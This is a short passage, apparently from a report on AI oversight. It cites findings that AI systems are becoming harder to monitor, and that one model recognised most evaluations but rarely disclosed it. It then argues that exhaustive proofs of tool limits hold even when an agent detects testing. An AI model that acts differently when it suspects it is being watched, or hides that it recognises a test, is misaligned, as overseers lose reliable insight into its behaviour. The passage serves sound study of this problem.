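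Reading what the model writes may not solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening. In an earlier test by the institute, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

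Exhaustive results are less vulnerable to the problem of agents behaving differently when they detect a test. If Gross and colleagues' taxi agent receives the same prompts at work as during the check, it can't tell the two apart, and if its output is deterministic, it gives the same replies. The proof about the payment tool doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so the £1,000 limit holds whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.
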